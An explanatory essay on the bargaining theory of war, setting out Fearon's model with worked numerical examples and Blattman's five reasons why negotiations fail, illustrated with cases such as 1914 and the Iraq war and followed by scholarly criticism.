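# Blattman's five reasons for war and the bargaining theory of conflict

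## Fearon's bargaining model and the puzzle of war

The bargaining theory of conflict treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as a province or control of a government, and either could fight for it. Fighting kills people and destroys part of the prize, so some peaceful division should leave both sides better off than war. The theory tries to explain why they sometimes fail to agree on one. The economist Chris Blattman brought it to a general audience in *Why We Fight* (2022), which lists five reasons why bargaining fails. Other writers now use it to argue about wars between great powers and about the race to build powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks.

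The idea goes back at least to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which the economist Thomas Schelling argued that most conflicts are bargaining situations. What each side can get depends on what the other chooses to do, and both have an interest in avoiding mutual damage. He thought war could be similar to a successful strike, which does not bankrupt the employer and may never take place at all if the threat is enough.

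Economists already had trouble explaining strikes. John Kennan argued, in a passage quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Why are there strikes?* (2007), that if a theory could predict when a strike would happen and how it would end, the union and the firm could agree on that outcome beforehand and avoid the cost of the strike. According to *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020), economists first attributed strikes to mistakes, and from the 1980s mostly to facts that one side knows and the other does not. Lawsuits pose the same puzzle, since a trial costs both parties money that a settlement would save, and legal scholars changed their explanation in much the same way.

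### Explanations that fall short

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon turned this reasoning into a test for theories of war. A theory must explain why the two sides failed to reach a deal that both would have preferred, not just why a leader might find fighting attractive. Fearon thought most standard explanations never address this question.

One common explanation for war is anarchy, the absence of any government above states. Kenneth Waltz argued that wars occur because nothing prevents them. Fearon agrees that nothing prevents them, but this only explains why states are free to fight, not why they do so when they are also free to reach a less destructive settlement.

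Another account, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita formalized, is that states go to war when they expect the gains to exceed the costs. Fearon replies that even a war worth fighting is worse than getting the same result without one. Because war is costly to both sides, there are settlements that both would prefer to fighting, and an account based on expected gains must also explain why they didn't agree to one.

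Miscalculation seems a more promising explanation. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon argues that such a disagreement can lead rational leaders to war only if something also stops them from sharing what they know. In his example, two sides dispute $100 and a war costs each of them $20. If both are certain of winning, each will hold out for $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. But people who reason well from the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so each side must know something that the other doesn't, and both would gain by sharing it.

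### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the prize.

On average, then, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any peaceful share larger than p − a. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 1 − p − b, which is to say any settlement in which A's share is smaller than p + b. Both sides prefer peace whenever

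p − a < A's share < p + b.

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful splits that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is a + b, the two sides' combined costs of war.

Suppose A and B are dividing a pie of 100. If they fight, the winner takes the whole pie, A wins 60% of the time, and each side loses 10. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, and war destroys the other 20. Both sides do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70. These numbers, like those in the later examples, are illustrations and not estimates of any real conflict.

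The peace need not be fair. If A's odds of winning rise to 90%, the range moves to shares between 80 and 100 for A, and B has to accept what little is left because it could expect little from a war. Relative strength determines where the range lies, and the costs of war determine how wide it is. Fearon measures those costs relative to the stakes, so when two sides care intensely about the prize, the same casualties count as a smaller cost and the range is narrower.

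Fearon needs three assumptions for the result. Both sides must understand that there is one true probability of victory, even if their guesses differ. The prize must be divisible. And leaders must not prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half. Fearon doubts that many leaders have liked risk this much, though he allows that Hitler may have.

If a bargaining range nearly always exists, a rationalist has to explain why two states would fail to find or agree on a settlement within it. Fearon thinks there are two good explanations.

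### Private information

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other cannot check. Suppose war still costs each side 10, but A does not know how strong B is. A strong B would win half the time, so it will accept no less than 50 − 10 = 40. A weak B would win only 20% of the time, so it will accept as little as 10. A makes one final offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

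Only two offers are worth A's while. Offering 40 buys peace with either kind of B and leaves A with 60 for certain. Offering 10 is a gamble: A keeps 90 if B is weak, but if B is strong there is a war, which is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to A. Writing q for the probability that B is weak, the low offer is worth

90q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 50q,

and this is more than 60 once q is above 0.4. So an A that thinks B is weak with a probability above 40% will rationally offer only 10. At 50% it is running an even chance of war. If B does turn out to be strong, each side comes away with an average of 40, when any split giving B between 40 and 60 would have been better for both. Neither has made an error of reasoning. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), describes A's choice as a trade-off between risk and return: a more generous offer is safer, but it costs more when the other side would have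 settled for less.

B cannot convince A that it is strong just by saying so, because a weak B would say the same thing to get 40 instead of 10. A knows this, so it has no reason to believe the claim. Fearon proves a more general result. Suppose B can announce anything it likes, and the announcement itself does not affect either side's payoffs. As long as A does not choose its demand at random, it will demand the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war will not change.

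Costly signals can help. These are actions that convey intentions believably because their drawbacks would deter an insincere actor. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who backed down. Such signals can also be dangerous. Mobilisation is informative partly because it creates a real risk of war, which a state reluctant to fight would be unwilling to take.

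Fearon finds both halves of the problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders also concealed how firmly they backed Austria because they feared looking like the aggressor, so Britain may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until late in the crisis.

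Russia and Japan went to war in 1904 more because they disagreed about military strength than because they disagreed about resolve. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japanese claims about the army, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

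Fearon raises a difficulty for his own account. If hidden military strength often caused wars, leaders who met unexpected stubbornness should have lowered their estimates of their own chances of victory. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, whereas leaders regularly revise their views of an opponent's resolve. Private information about resolve is therefore better supported as a cause of war than private information about strength. Many disagreements about strength may instead come from the ordinary limits of human judgement.

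Powell has two further objections to explaining war by private information. First, 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years, and it is hard to believe that the fighters were still learning about each other at the end. Second, in the standard models, a state that knew exactly what its opponent would accept would always prefer to concede it. But as British leaders learned more about Hitler's aims, they became surer that they could not live with them, and in 1939 they went to war.

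### Commitment problems

Both of Powell's complaints point to Fearon's other answer, the commitment problem. Here, a deal both sides would prefer to war fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop that side from doing so. This can happen even when both sides have complete information.

The usual cause is a power shift, meaning that both sides expect the odds of winning a war to change. Suppose two sides must divide a pie of 100 in each of two years. A war now would settle the division for both years and cost each side a total of 20, while a war next year would settle only that year and cost each side 10. The declining side has a 90% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance next year.

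If the declining side fights now, it can expect 90% of 200, minus 20, which is 160. If it waits, the rising side could expect 90 − 10 = 80 from a war next year, so the rising side can demand at least 80 then and leave the declining side at most 20. Even if the rising side gives up this year's entire pie, peace is worth at most 100 + 20 = 120 to the declining side, so the declining side attacks. A war started to stop a rival from becoming stronger later is called a preventive war.

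War would waste a considerable amount. Fighting now is worth nothing to the rising side (10% of 200, less 20), so both sides would be better off splitting the two-year total, with 170 for the declining side and 30 for the riser. But even if the declining side took the whole of the first pie, it would need another 70 from the second. The riser can promise to accept the remaining 30, but both sides know it would have no reason to keep that promise next year, when it could insist on 80.

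Peace can hold if the shift in power is smaller. Suppose the declining side's odds of winning are 70% now and 30% next year. War now is worth 140 − 20 = 120 to the declining side, and the rising side can demand only 70 − 10 = 60 next year. Peace is then worth up to 140 to the declining side, which is more than war.

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the rising side's gain in power, measured by what it could secure through fighting, is larger than the surplus that peace would save. In both examples the surplus is 40, the combined cost of a war now. In the first, what the rising side could secure by force jumps from 0 to 80, a gain larger than the surplus. In the second it goes from 40 to 60, and the first year's concessions can cover a gain of 20.

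In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, and it need not fear being attacked. German leaders in 1914 worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, and Russia could not credibly have promised to hold back there. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

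First-strike advantages create a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. In the model, no split is stable if striking first rather than second raises A's chance of winning by more than a + b, the combined costs of war. If war costs each side 10, and A wins 65% of the time when it strikes first and 55% when B does, any share for A between 55 and 65 will keep the peace. If those odds are 75% and 45% instead, A will attack unless it gets at least 65, and B will attack if A gets more than 55.

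Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever caused a war by being so large that it eliminated the bargaining range. Europe's leaders in 1914 overestimated the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the range and make other problems harder to solve. Powell treats them as a kind of power shift, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

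The prize can also be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, in part because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. If each concession changes the military odds only slightly, the stronger side can keep taking a little at a time without a war. Powell explains that the danger of war arises when a piece of territory, such as a mountain pass or river line, sharply alters the odds as soon as it changes hands.

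### Stakes that nobody can divide

Fearon accepts that an indivisible stake could in principle make war rational, since there may be no split inside the bargaining range. A throne, for example, seems indivisible because only one prince can sit on it, and a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne helped bring on the Franco-Prussian war. But Fearon doubts that indivisibility often makes war rational, because states can pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns. They can also use lotteries, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts.

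Powell argues that indivisible stakes are commitment problems too. Suppose the pie of 100 can only go whole to one side, and that A would again win a war 60% of the time, with each side losing 10 from the fighting. War is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. A lottery giving A a 60% chance of the prize destroys nothing, so it is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, and both prefer it to war. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, and war is still worth 30 to it, so it would rather fight than accept the result. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. By the same argument, a leader's taste for gambling doesn't remove the bargaining range either, because a lottery that destroys nothing is always better than a war with the same odds.

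Powell also describes a commitment problem that involves no power shift. Most models include the cost of fighting but not the cost of staying armed. A state that expects to pay for deterrence indefinitely may come to prefer one war that could end the expense. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the price of deterring the Soviet Union forever might "drive us to war".

The list may still be incomplete. Fernandez and Glazer, in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, model wage talks in which the union decides each period whether to strike. They find equilibria with several periods of strikes before any agreement, even though both sides are rational and fully informed, and they extend the point to wars. Powell considers models of this type a weak answer to the puzzle because the same games usually have peaceful equilibria that are better for everyone. Without a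 reason why the players would end up in a bad equilibrium, the waste remains unexplained.

### The actors in the model

The model so far treats each state as a single rational person who bears the costs of the wars they start. Fearon assumed this deliberately to find out what could cause war even under those conditions, but he says that irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the costs, matter a great deal in practice. The costs a and b are what the people who choose between war and peace expect to lose, which may be very different from what their countries lose. Powell sketches a case in which a faction that expects victory to keep it in office fights a war that its country as a whole would have done better to settle. Likewise, the two sides can use p to reach a deal only if they estimate it without wishful thinking. Blattman begins his additions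 to the model by relaxing these assumptions.

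## Blattman's five reasons why bargaining fails

Blattman is an economist and political scientist at the University of Chicago who has studied a civil war in northern Uganda, violence in post-war Liberia, and gangs in Colombia and Chicago. *Why We Fight* aims to explain to general readers what decades of research in game theory and psychology have found about why groups fight, and to sort the many explanations of war into five reasons.

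### The war that never happened

In *Why We Fight*, Blattman describes two rival gangs with members on the same cell block of a prison in Medellín, Colombia. According to getAbstract's *Avoiding War*, the gangs were Pachelly, which had long held power, and El Mesa, which was gaining territory and recruits. In 2012 a quarrel over a game of billiards ended in a shooting that hit 23 prisoners and guards but killed nobody. Revenge killings followed, and gangs across the city took sides.

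Blattman calls this the Billiards War, although the two gangs never went to war. Medellín's big crime bosses supply the street gangs with drugs, and a gang war costs the bosses sales and attracts the police. The bosses made the two gangs talk and threatened to punish them if they fought. Medellín has hundreds of gangs and perhaps 12,000 armed young men, yet Blattman has put its homicide rate at a third to a half of Chicago's.

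In *The Roots of War*, Blattman (2022) uses "war" to mean any prolonged violent struggle between groups, from villages and gangs to nations. He reports that when social scientists counted rivalries between groups, fewer than one in a thousand turned violent. The figure must depend on what counts as a rivalry, but even if it were much higher, peace would still be the normal outcome.

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Blattman argues that rivals who stay at peace often have old hatreds, poverty, blundering leaders and plenty of weapons, the same things that anyone working backwards from a war will probably find. He compares analysts who study only wars to intensive-care doctors who have forgotten that most people are healthy. A good explanation of a war has to identify something that was missing when similar rivals compromised, and Blattman thinks there are five candidates.

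### Unchecked interests

Blattman's first reason drops Fearon's single decision-maker. Those who decide on war may not bear its costs, or may gain from it privately.

In the example of the pie of 100, A wins a war 60% of the time and each side loses 10 from the fighting, so any share for A between 50 and 70 keeps the peace. If A's leader bears only 2 of the 10 lost, war is worth 58 to the leader, and the bargaining range shrinks to shares between 58 and 70. If war also brings the leader a private gain worth 15, it is worth 73, more than the 70 B would concede at most. Warlords in Liberia made such gains by exporting diamonds and timber amid the disorder.

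Blattman chose George Washington as a less obvious example. As a young surveyor, Washington staked claims in the Ohio River Valley, where France was building forts. In 1754, aged 22, he led a militia for his wealthy patrons and ambushed a French party that had come to negotiate, which helped set off the Seven Years' War. By the 1770s Britain had invalidated some of his landholdings and promised most of the valley to Canada, so he stood to lose a fortune if the colonies stayed British. Blattman thinks such interests made peace more fragile but don't explain the American Revolution by themselves. Overcoming Bias' *Land Speculators Made U.S* quotes the passage at length and notes that Jeff Hummel, a historian of early America, disagrees with many aspects of it.

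Historical cases like this cannot separate private interest from conviction, since Washington may have sincerely believed in independence while also caring about his land. McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017), in *No Kin in the Game*, found a way to separate the two using US congressional votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974, a period that covers both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They classified 140 votes as clearly for or against the draft and gathered family records for 2,287 legislators and their 5,737 children.

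The study compares legislators with draft-age sons to those with draft-age daughters, controlling for their numbers of children and sons. The sex of a child is close to random, so the two groups should otherwise vote alike. Legislators with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription than those with draft-age daughters. Average support was 58%. Legislators whose sons were just too old for the draft were 18.8 points more likely to support conscription than those whose sons were just young enough to be drafted. The same comparison for daughters showed no significant difference.

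The average legislator was 12.7 points more likely to support conscription a year after their youngest son passed the age limit than a year before. Having a son at risk may have taught legislators how the draft burdens everyone, but that would not explain the change, because they would not forget it once their own sons were safe.

This is strong evidence that private costs influence decisions about war, even in a democracy. It doesn't show that leaders with nothing at stake are too ready to fight. During World War I, when conscription was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election, so their private interests seem to have led them to vote against what voters wanted. The votes were also about how to raise an army, and only indirectly about whether to go to war. For the theory, McGuirk and colleagues cite a model by Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, in which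 a leader's private stake can cause war even if the two sides can make binding payments to each other.

### Intangible incentives

People sometimes value something that only fighting brings, such as vengeance or glory, or refuse to compromise on a principle. Blattman calls these intangible incentives. He keeps Fearon's assumption that each side pursues its aims rationally, but drops the assumptions that the sides care only about the disputed prize and that fighting brings only losses.

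A desire for vengeance offsets part of what a side loses by fighting. If A would give up 12 to see B suffer, war is worth 62 to A instead of 50, and only a deal that gives A between 62 and 70 will keep the peace. A principle narrows the range directly by ruling out some deals. Suppose B could expect only 30 from a war but considers any share below 45 a surrender of its liberty. A can then have at most 55, so the range shrinks to between 50 and 55 for A. If B's principle requires 55, no deal is possible, because A would get at most 45 and can get 50 by fighting.

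Blattman's example is the American revolutionaries, who refused partial sovereignty even though their military weakness would normally have forced them to accept it. In UChicago News' *New book examines roots of violence, paths to peace*, he calls a similar refusal by the Ukrainians in 2022 "noble intransigence". He doesn't consider it a mistake, since people who fight for a principle may stand by the choice afterwards. Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes often cause war, since states can usually trade one thing for another. But a side that thinks the trade itself is wrong will refuse it.

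These values can also prevent wars. Anthropologists write of "peace in the feud", in which people avoid insulting each other because they know an insult will start a cycle of revenge. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Blattman says that concern for human rights can also make war either less or more likely. People who care about foreigners count their deaths as a reason not to fight, but they may also refuse the ugly compromises with dictators that would keep the peace.

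### Uncertainty

Blattman's third reason is what Fearon calls private information. It drops only the model's assumption that each side knows the other's strength and resolve. A bargaining range still exists, but neither side can be sure where it lies, and each may bluff to get a better deal.

Blattman compares the problem to poker, where a player who always folds or always calls is easy to exploit. Suppose B has an 80% chance of being weak and a 20% chance of being strong. B can settle for 20 or demand 40. If B demands 40, A must concede or fight. A war leaves A with 70 and B with 10 if B is weak, and each with 40 if B is strong.

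If A always conceded, every weak B would bluff, and A would do better to fight, which would yield 64 on average, than to concede, which would yield 60. If A always fought, no weak B would bluff, so A would fight only strong opponents and get 40 when it could have conceded and got 60. Neither policy is stable. In equilibrium, a weak B bluffs half the time, and A fights two-thirds of the time when B stands firm. Both sides are playing as well as they can, yet 40% of these disputes end in war.

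Uncertainty explains brief fights better than long ones. Border skirmishes and drive-by shootings can be ways to show strength, and once serious fighting starts, both sides soon learn what they were unsure of. Blattman thinks this can take months, but seldom years.

Uncertainty can prolong a war if other rivals are watching. Blattman describes a Chicago gang leader who was robbed while selling drugs because the thieves thought he was weak. He shot the man who robbed him, and had to do the same a few more times before his reputation protected him. Blattman thinks the United States stayed in Afghanistan for 20 years partly for a similar reason, to deter other governments from sheltering terrorists. He puts the cost at 1% of GDP a year or less. But a motive like this is easy to attribute to any long war after the fact.

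### Commitment problems

In his account of commitment problems, Blattman keeps all of Fearon's assumptions, including full information. A power shift moves the bargaining range, so a split that both sides would accept today may fall outside next year's range. Blattman treats the phrase "closing window of opportunity" as a sign of a possible commitment problem.

He applies the idea to the Peloponnesian War between Athens and Sparta, while admitting that he is no expert on ancient Greece. Korkyra, a neutral state, had the second-largest navy in Greece after Athens. Athens would have preferred it to stay neutral, but Korkyra drifted towards the Athenian side. An alliance would have changed the balance of power permanently, and Sparta attacked before that could happen. Shifting alliances can keep any one state from becoming too strong, but here a possible alliance created the power shift.

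Fighting resolves uncertainty but not commitment problems. After three years of war, each side may know exactly how strong the other is and still have no reason to trust its promises. Some scholars trace every long war to a commitment problem, a claim Blattman considers slightly exaggerated.

### Misperceptions

The fifth reason, misperception, drops Fearon's assumption that people who see the same evidence will reach the same estimate. Misperceptions are persistent errors of judgement about oneself or the enemy, as distinct from honest uncertainty. In the standard example, A has a 60% chance of winning and B has 40%. If A wrongly believes that its chance is 80%, it will demand at least 70, which is the most that B would concede, so the bargaining range disappears. The same happens whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 120% or more, because the excess over 100%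 is then at least as large as the combined cost of 20.

Blattman thinks most of the biases psychologists have proposed matter little in war, because the stakes are high and large organisations have years to notice a mistake. Anger, for example, may have mattered in August 1914, but it cannot explain why armies were still fighting in 1917. He looks instead for errors that survive inside bureaucracies, such as projection, in which people draw a wrong conclusion from what they happen to know and apply it to others. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, suggests that groups can make such errors worse, because an official who explains the enemy's point of view may seem to be defending it.

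Another reason is overconfidence. Mutual fund managers overrate themselves even though they get constant feedback and large rewards for accuracy. Blattman reasons that if overconfidence survives there, it must survive in politics, where feedback is much slower. Wiblin objects that people often underrate themselves at unfamiliar, difficult tasks with a clear result, such as running a marathon, and war has some of these features. Blattman replies that leaders need not be typical, since overconfident people may be more likely to become leaders.

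Blattman admits that the psychological evidence on misperceptions is uneven and that nobody has a good account of why organisations fail to correct them. The argument that misperceptions make bargaining fail therefore relies more on theory and case histories than on experiments.

Some of the five reasons depart further from Fearon than others. In *Teaching Why We Fight to PhD & Advanced Masters Students*, Blattman puts uncertainty and commitment problems under "rationalist warfare", intangible incentives and misperceptions under "non-standard theories", and unchecked interests under both.

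### All five in 1914

A familiar account of World War I blames the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and the poor judgement of Europe's leaders. Four of the five reasons are easy to find in that account. The leaders answered to few of the people who would die in the war. Nationalism gave them a reason to fight besides territory. They were uncertain about each other's resolve. They also misjudged the war, although Blattman says most of them never believed it would be over by Christmas.

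But most of this had been true for years. Blattman lists crises that the same leaders had survived without a general war, including a standoff between Britain and France in Sudan in 1898, Austria's seizure of Bosnia in 1908 and the two Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. Assassinations were also fairly common, and few led to wars. He compares the archduke's murder to the pneumonia that kills an 85-year-old, which is the immediate cause of death but which a healthier patient would have recovered from.

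Blattman thinks the underlying cause of World War I was Germany's fear of Russia. Some German generals expected Russia to become too strong to resist by 1917 or 1918, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back. Blattman accepts some historians' objection that war was still avoidable. In his view, the commitment problem left few acceptable deals, and unchecked leaders, nationalism and misperceptions kept Europe from reaching one of them.

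This goes further than Fearon, who thought that fear of Russia made Germany more willing to take risks but did not cause the war by itself. Blattman's explanation also has some difficulty with his own test, because Russia was already growing stronger during the Balkan wars. His best answer is that Germany had less and less time to fight before Russia became too strong, so each crisis gave it more reason to fight than the last. That would make war more likely as the years passed, but the assassination is still needed to explain why it came in 1914.

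In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Chris Blattman on War and Centralized Power* (2022), Blattman describes splinter groups that answer only to themselves as little pockets of autocracy. Tyler Cowen objects that this looks like the opposite of centralised power, and that World War I came about partly because smaller countries dragged in larger ones. Blattman replies only that researchers still understand coalitions poorly.

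### Why the reasons act together

War is usually so costly that one reason alone does not eliminate the bargaining range, though Blattman thinks it sometimes can. Suppose A's leader feels only half the cost of war, which raises the smallest share A will accept from 50 to 55. A taste for glory worth 5 raises it to 60, and overestimating the chance of victory by five percentage points raises it to 65. B will still concede up to 70, so peace remains possible, but only a quarter of the original range is left. A modest power shift or one wrong guess about B could now start a war that the two sides could have avoided with a wider range.

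The five reasons also reinforce one another, and Blattman argues that concentrated power makes all of them worse. An autocrat can ignore the costs of war and pursue a personal ideology. Advisers are afraid to deliver bad news, so errors persist. Outsiders find it harder to predict what one person will do, and nobody can hold that person to a promise. Blattman told Cowen that concentrated power is perhaps the most important influence on whether countries go to war, and the one his fellow political economists discuss least.

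### Causes Blattman thinks overrated

Blattman asks whether a proposed cause of war changes the incentive to avoid fighting or only changes how much each side can demand. For example, better weapons may allow a state to demand a larger share of what is in dispute without making war more likely.

Blattman is sceptical of "water wars" for a similar reason. When water becomes scarce, rivals compete for it more bitterly, but fighting is still costly and they can still divide the water. In Fearon's terms, a more valuable prize makes the costs of war smaller by comparison, so scarcity could narrow the bargaining range but would not normally eliminate it. Blattman says that studies which include places with scarce water and no war find no consistent link between the two. The evidence that climate change leads to war is somewhat stronger, and he regards it as an unsolved puzzle.

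Blattman also thinks poverty starts few wars, though it may prolong them, since a farmer whose crops have failed has more reason to take a soldier's pay. Poor countries have more wars, but war also causes poverty. He thinks researchers have overstated poverty's role partly because rainfall and commodity prices are easier to measure than commitment problems and ideologies.

Men commit most violence between individuals, but Blattman says that studies find little difference in how likely male and female leaders are to go to war. McGuirk and colleagues cite research by Dube and Harish which found that European states ruled by queens were more likely to experience conflict than those ruled by kings. Blattman allows that a woman leading a government of men is not a fair test of what women in power would do. He expects giving women the vote to make countries more peaceful whatever women think about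 war, because leaders then have to answer to more of the people war harms.

### Diagnosis before remedy

Blattman complains that outsiders who try to end civil wars in Africa often bring the same package: mediators, a disarmament programme, peacekeepers, a truth commission and elections within two years. Cities likewise copy whatever policing method worked elsewhere. He compares this to a doctor who prescribes radiation therapy before asking what is wrong.

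The remedy should depend on why bargaining fails. When Medellín's gangs ignore the costs of fighting or want revenge, the crime bosses threaten them, since more talking would do little to restrain a gang leader who profits from war. When the gangs are unsure of each other or cannot trust each other's promises, the bosses bring them to a negotiating table called La Oficina, where they can get guarantees and exchange information. A threat would not show them how strong their rivals are.

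Blattman distrusts anyone who is very confident about which reason caused a war. He and a Russian colleague, an eminent game theorist, disagree about whether Russia's invasion of Ukraine was mainly strategic or irrational, and he says whichever of them is wrong would be recommending a terrible solution.

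## Whether the framework explains wars or only sorts them

If the remedy for a war depends on its cause, someone has to be able to tell which of the five reasons applies. Blattman doesn't claim that his list alone is enough to do this. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours in April 2022, Rob Wiblin asked him what other scholars would find most controversial in his book. Blattman answered that he had tried to avoid controversy by not saying how any particular war began. "I just am trying to classify people's explanations," he said, and he described this as partly a way to keep everybody happy.

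*Data and Five Reasons for War*, a sympathetic online chapter, likewise calls the five reasons "not really a theory of war" but a framework for organising explanations, though one with roots in Fearon's theory. If the reasons are only headings, a war that fits none of them would show that the list is incomplete, not that a theory is wrong. Some political scientists think five headings are too many and that private information and commitment problems provide most of the explanation. Other critics think the approach overemphasises strategy and neglects what leaders believe.

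### Iraq and the case for fewer reasons

Fearon held that "essentially just two mechanisms" can explain war between strictly rational states. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that the 2003 invasion of Iraq can be explained without assuming irrational leaders, even though the weapons programmes that the United States went to war to stop did not exist.

Earlier models treated power shifts as events that just happen, such as one economy outgrowing another. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state chooses whether to build weapons, which takes time. If its rival could detect every attempt, the threat of an immediate attack would deter the state from trying. War becomes possible when the rival might miss an attempt until it is too late. It becomes more likely as detection gets worse, and as the expected losses from a preventive war shrink relative to the power shift it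 would stop.

Suppose a preventive war would do the United States 10 units of harm, and an Iraqi bomb it failed to notice would do 200. War is then the better choice whenever the chance of a hidden nuclear programme is above 5%. Against a state that could hit back harder, war might do 100 units of harm and prevent 150, so the chance would have to be above 67%. This is roughly how Debs and Monteiro explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which really had a nuclear programme but could have done enormous damage with conventional weapons. The September 11 attacks explain the timing, because they made American leaders less confident of spotting a threat and more afraid of missing one.

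David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, had already reached a different verdict in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010). He accepts that Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed. But he thinks the problem was insoluble because the Bush administration believed Saddam Hussein was uniquely evil, and because Saddam could not reassure Washington while also trying to frighten Iran and his opponents at home. Lake, who says he is often seen as a defender of rationalist theory, calls for a new behavioural theory of war.

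The two sides then argued about Iraq on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Lake wrote that everyone in the administration was convinced Iraq was developing forbidden weapons, which leaves little of the uncertainty that the model relies on. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not certain Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. They also pointed out that Saddam had been speaking to several audiences for more than a decade, so that alone cannot explain why war came in 2003.

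Their disagreement about costs matters more. Lake says the administration defined success as removing Saddam and failed to consider the anarchy that might follow. Debs and Monteiro answer that misperceptions were not necessary for the war and so were not really causes of it. But in their model, war is attractive partly because leaders expect its costs to be low. If the United States in the example had expected a cost of 100 instead of 10, war would have been worthwhile only if the chance of a hidden programme exceeded 50%. An error about costs can therefore determine whether war occurs, even if every later step is rational. Lake argues that constructing a rational model that predicts a war "does not make it the right model".

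Debs and Monteiro have a stronger objection, which is that a theory that allows for any kind of mistake by states can never be proved wrong. They ask anyone who blames irrationality to say which biases matter and in which wars. Blattman partly does this by focusing on errors that survive inside large organisations, but he can't say in advance which governments will make them.

A theorem by the political scientists Fey and Ramsay also limits what honest uncertainty can explain. They show that confidence on both sides, a common explanation for war, cannot lead rational opponents to fight if war is known to be wasteful, requires both sides' consent and is plainly about to begin. Each side should take the other's willingness to fight as a sign that it knows something, and lower its own expectations. If both sides still go to war confident under those conditions, misperception is a better explanation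 than uncertainty. The theorem doesn't cover a war that one side can start alone.

In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) report that widely used textbooks now treat war as a bargaining failure, and that the major challenge to this view is doubt about whether leaders are rational. Many scholars have responded by still assuming rationality, but of leaders, advisers and voters instead of whole states. This brings in Blattman's first reason, unchecked interests, which strict rationalists can accept without giving up much. Hegre, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, praises Blattman's book for emphasising unchecked interests, because rationalist accounts often leave out how unevenly the costs of war fall within a group.

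### Critics who would start elsewhere

Walter Clemens, who reviewed Blattman's book for the *New York Journal of Books*, admired it but wondered whether Medellín's drug gangs are smarter than the people who rule great powers. Informed Europeans knew in 1914 that war would be a catastrophe. Clemens thinks neither the American government in 2003 nor the Russian government in 2022 seriously studied how long or destructive its war might be. In his view, explaining these three wars takes a psychiatrist, not a game theorist, and none of Blattman's recommendations could have prevented them.

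Wiblin raised a milder version of this with Blattman, suggesting that countries that start wars of choice seldom seem to benefit. Blattman replied that a fair count must include the threats that worked. In Haiti, a coup leader gave in when American planes carrying the invasion force were in the air, and few people remember it because no war followed. Russia got much of what it wanted from Belarus without fighting. Clemens's three cases are all wars, so they can't show that leaders usually miscalculate. But Blattman's reply doesn't show that leaders calculated well in those three wars, which are the cases that need explaining.

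The economist Christopher Coyne raises a different concern in a review for the Independent Institute. He compares the book with *Stable Peace* (1978), in which Kenneth Boulding rejected the search for universal causes of war. Boulding thought of peace as a system that, like a bridge, has some strength and is under some strain. It can fail because it is too weak or because the load is too heavy, and a list of causes doesn't distinguish between the two. Coyne considers Blattman's project compatible with this view, since the five reasons are meant to interact. Blattman's account of 1914, which likens the outbreak of war to a frail patient dying of an ordinary illness, is close to Boulding's.

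Boulding also thought that random factors made such systems extremely hard to predict. Lake and Wan reach a similar conclusion from within bargaining theory. They argue that if rivals cannot see each other's private information, a scholar watching them can't either. Failing to predict a particular war therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it means the theory has to be tested on patterns across many wars, which requires measuring the reasons.

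### Gaps in the list

Measurement may be the framework's most serious weakness. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin brought up *Only the Dead*, in which the political scientist Bear Braumoeller finds that the sizes of wars fit a power law, meaning that most wars are small and a few are enormous. This pattern is consistent with chance alone deciding which small wars become large. Blattman replied that what looks like chance may be unmeasured causes. No dataset records whether a war involved a commitment problem or a principle that one side would not trade, and there have been few wars to study. Although he works mostly as a statistician, he relies on case histories and theory to explain why wars begin or escalate.

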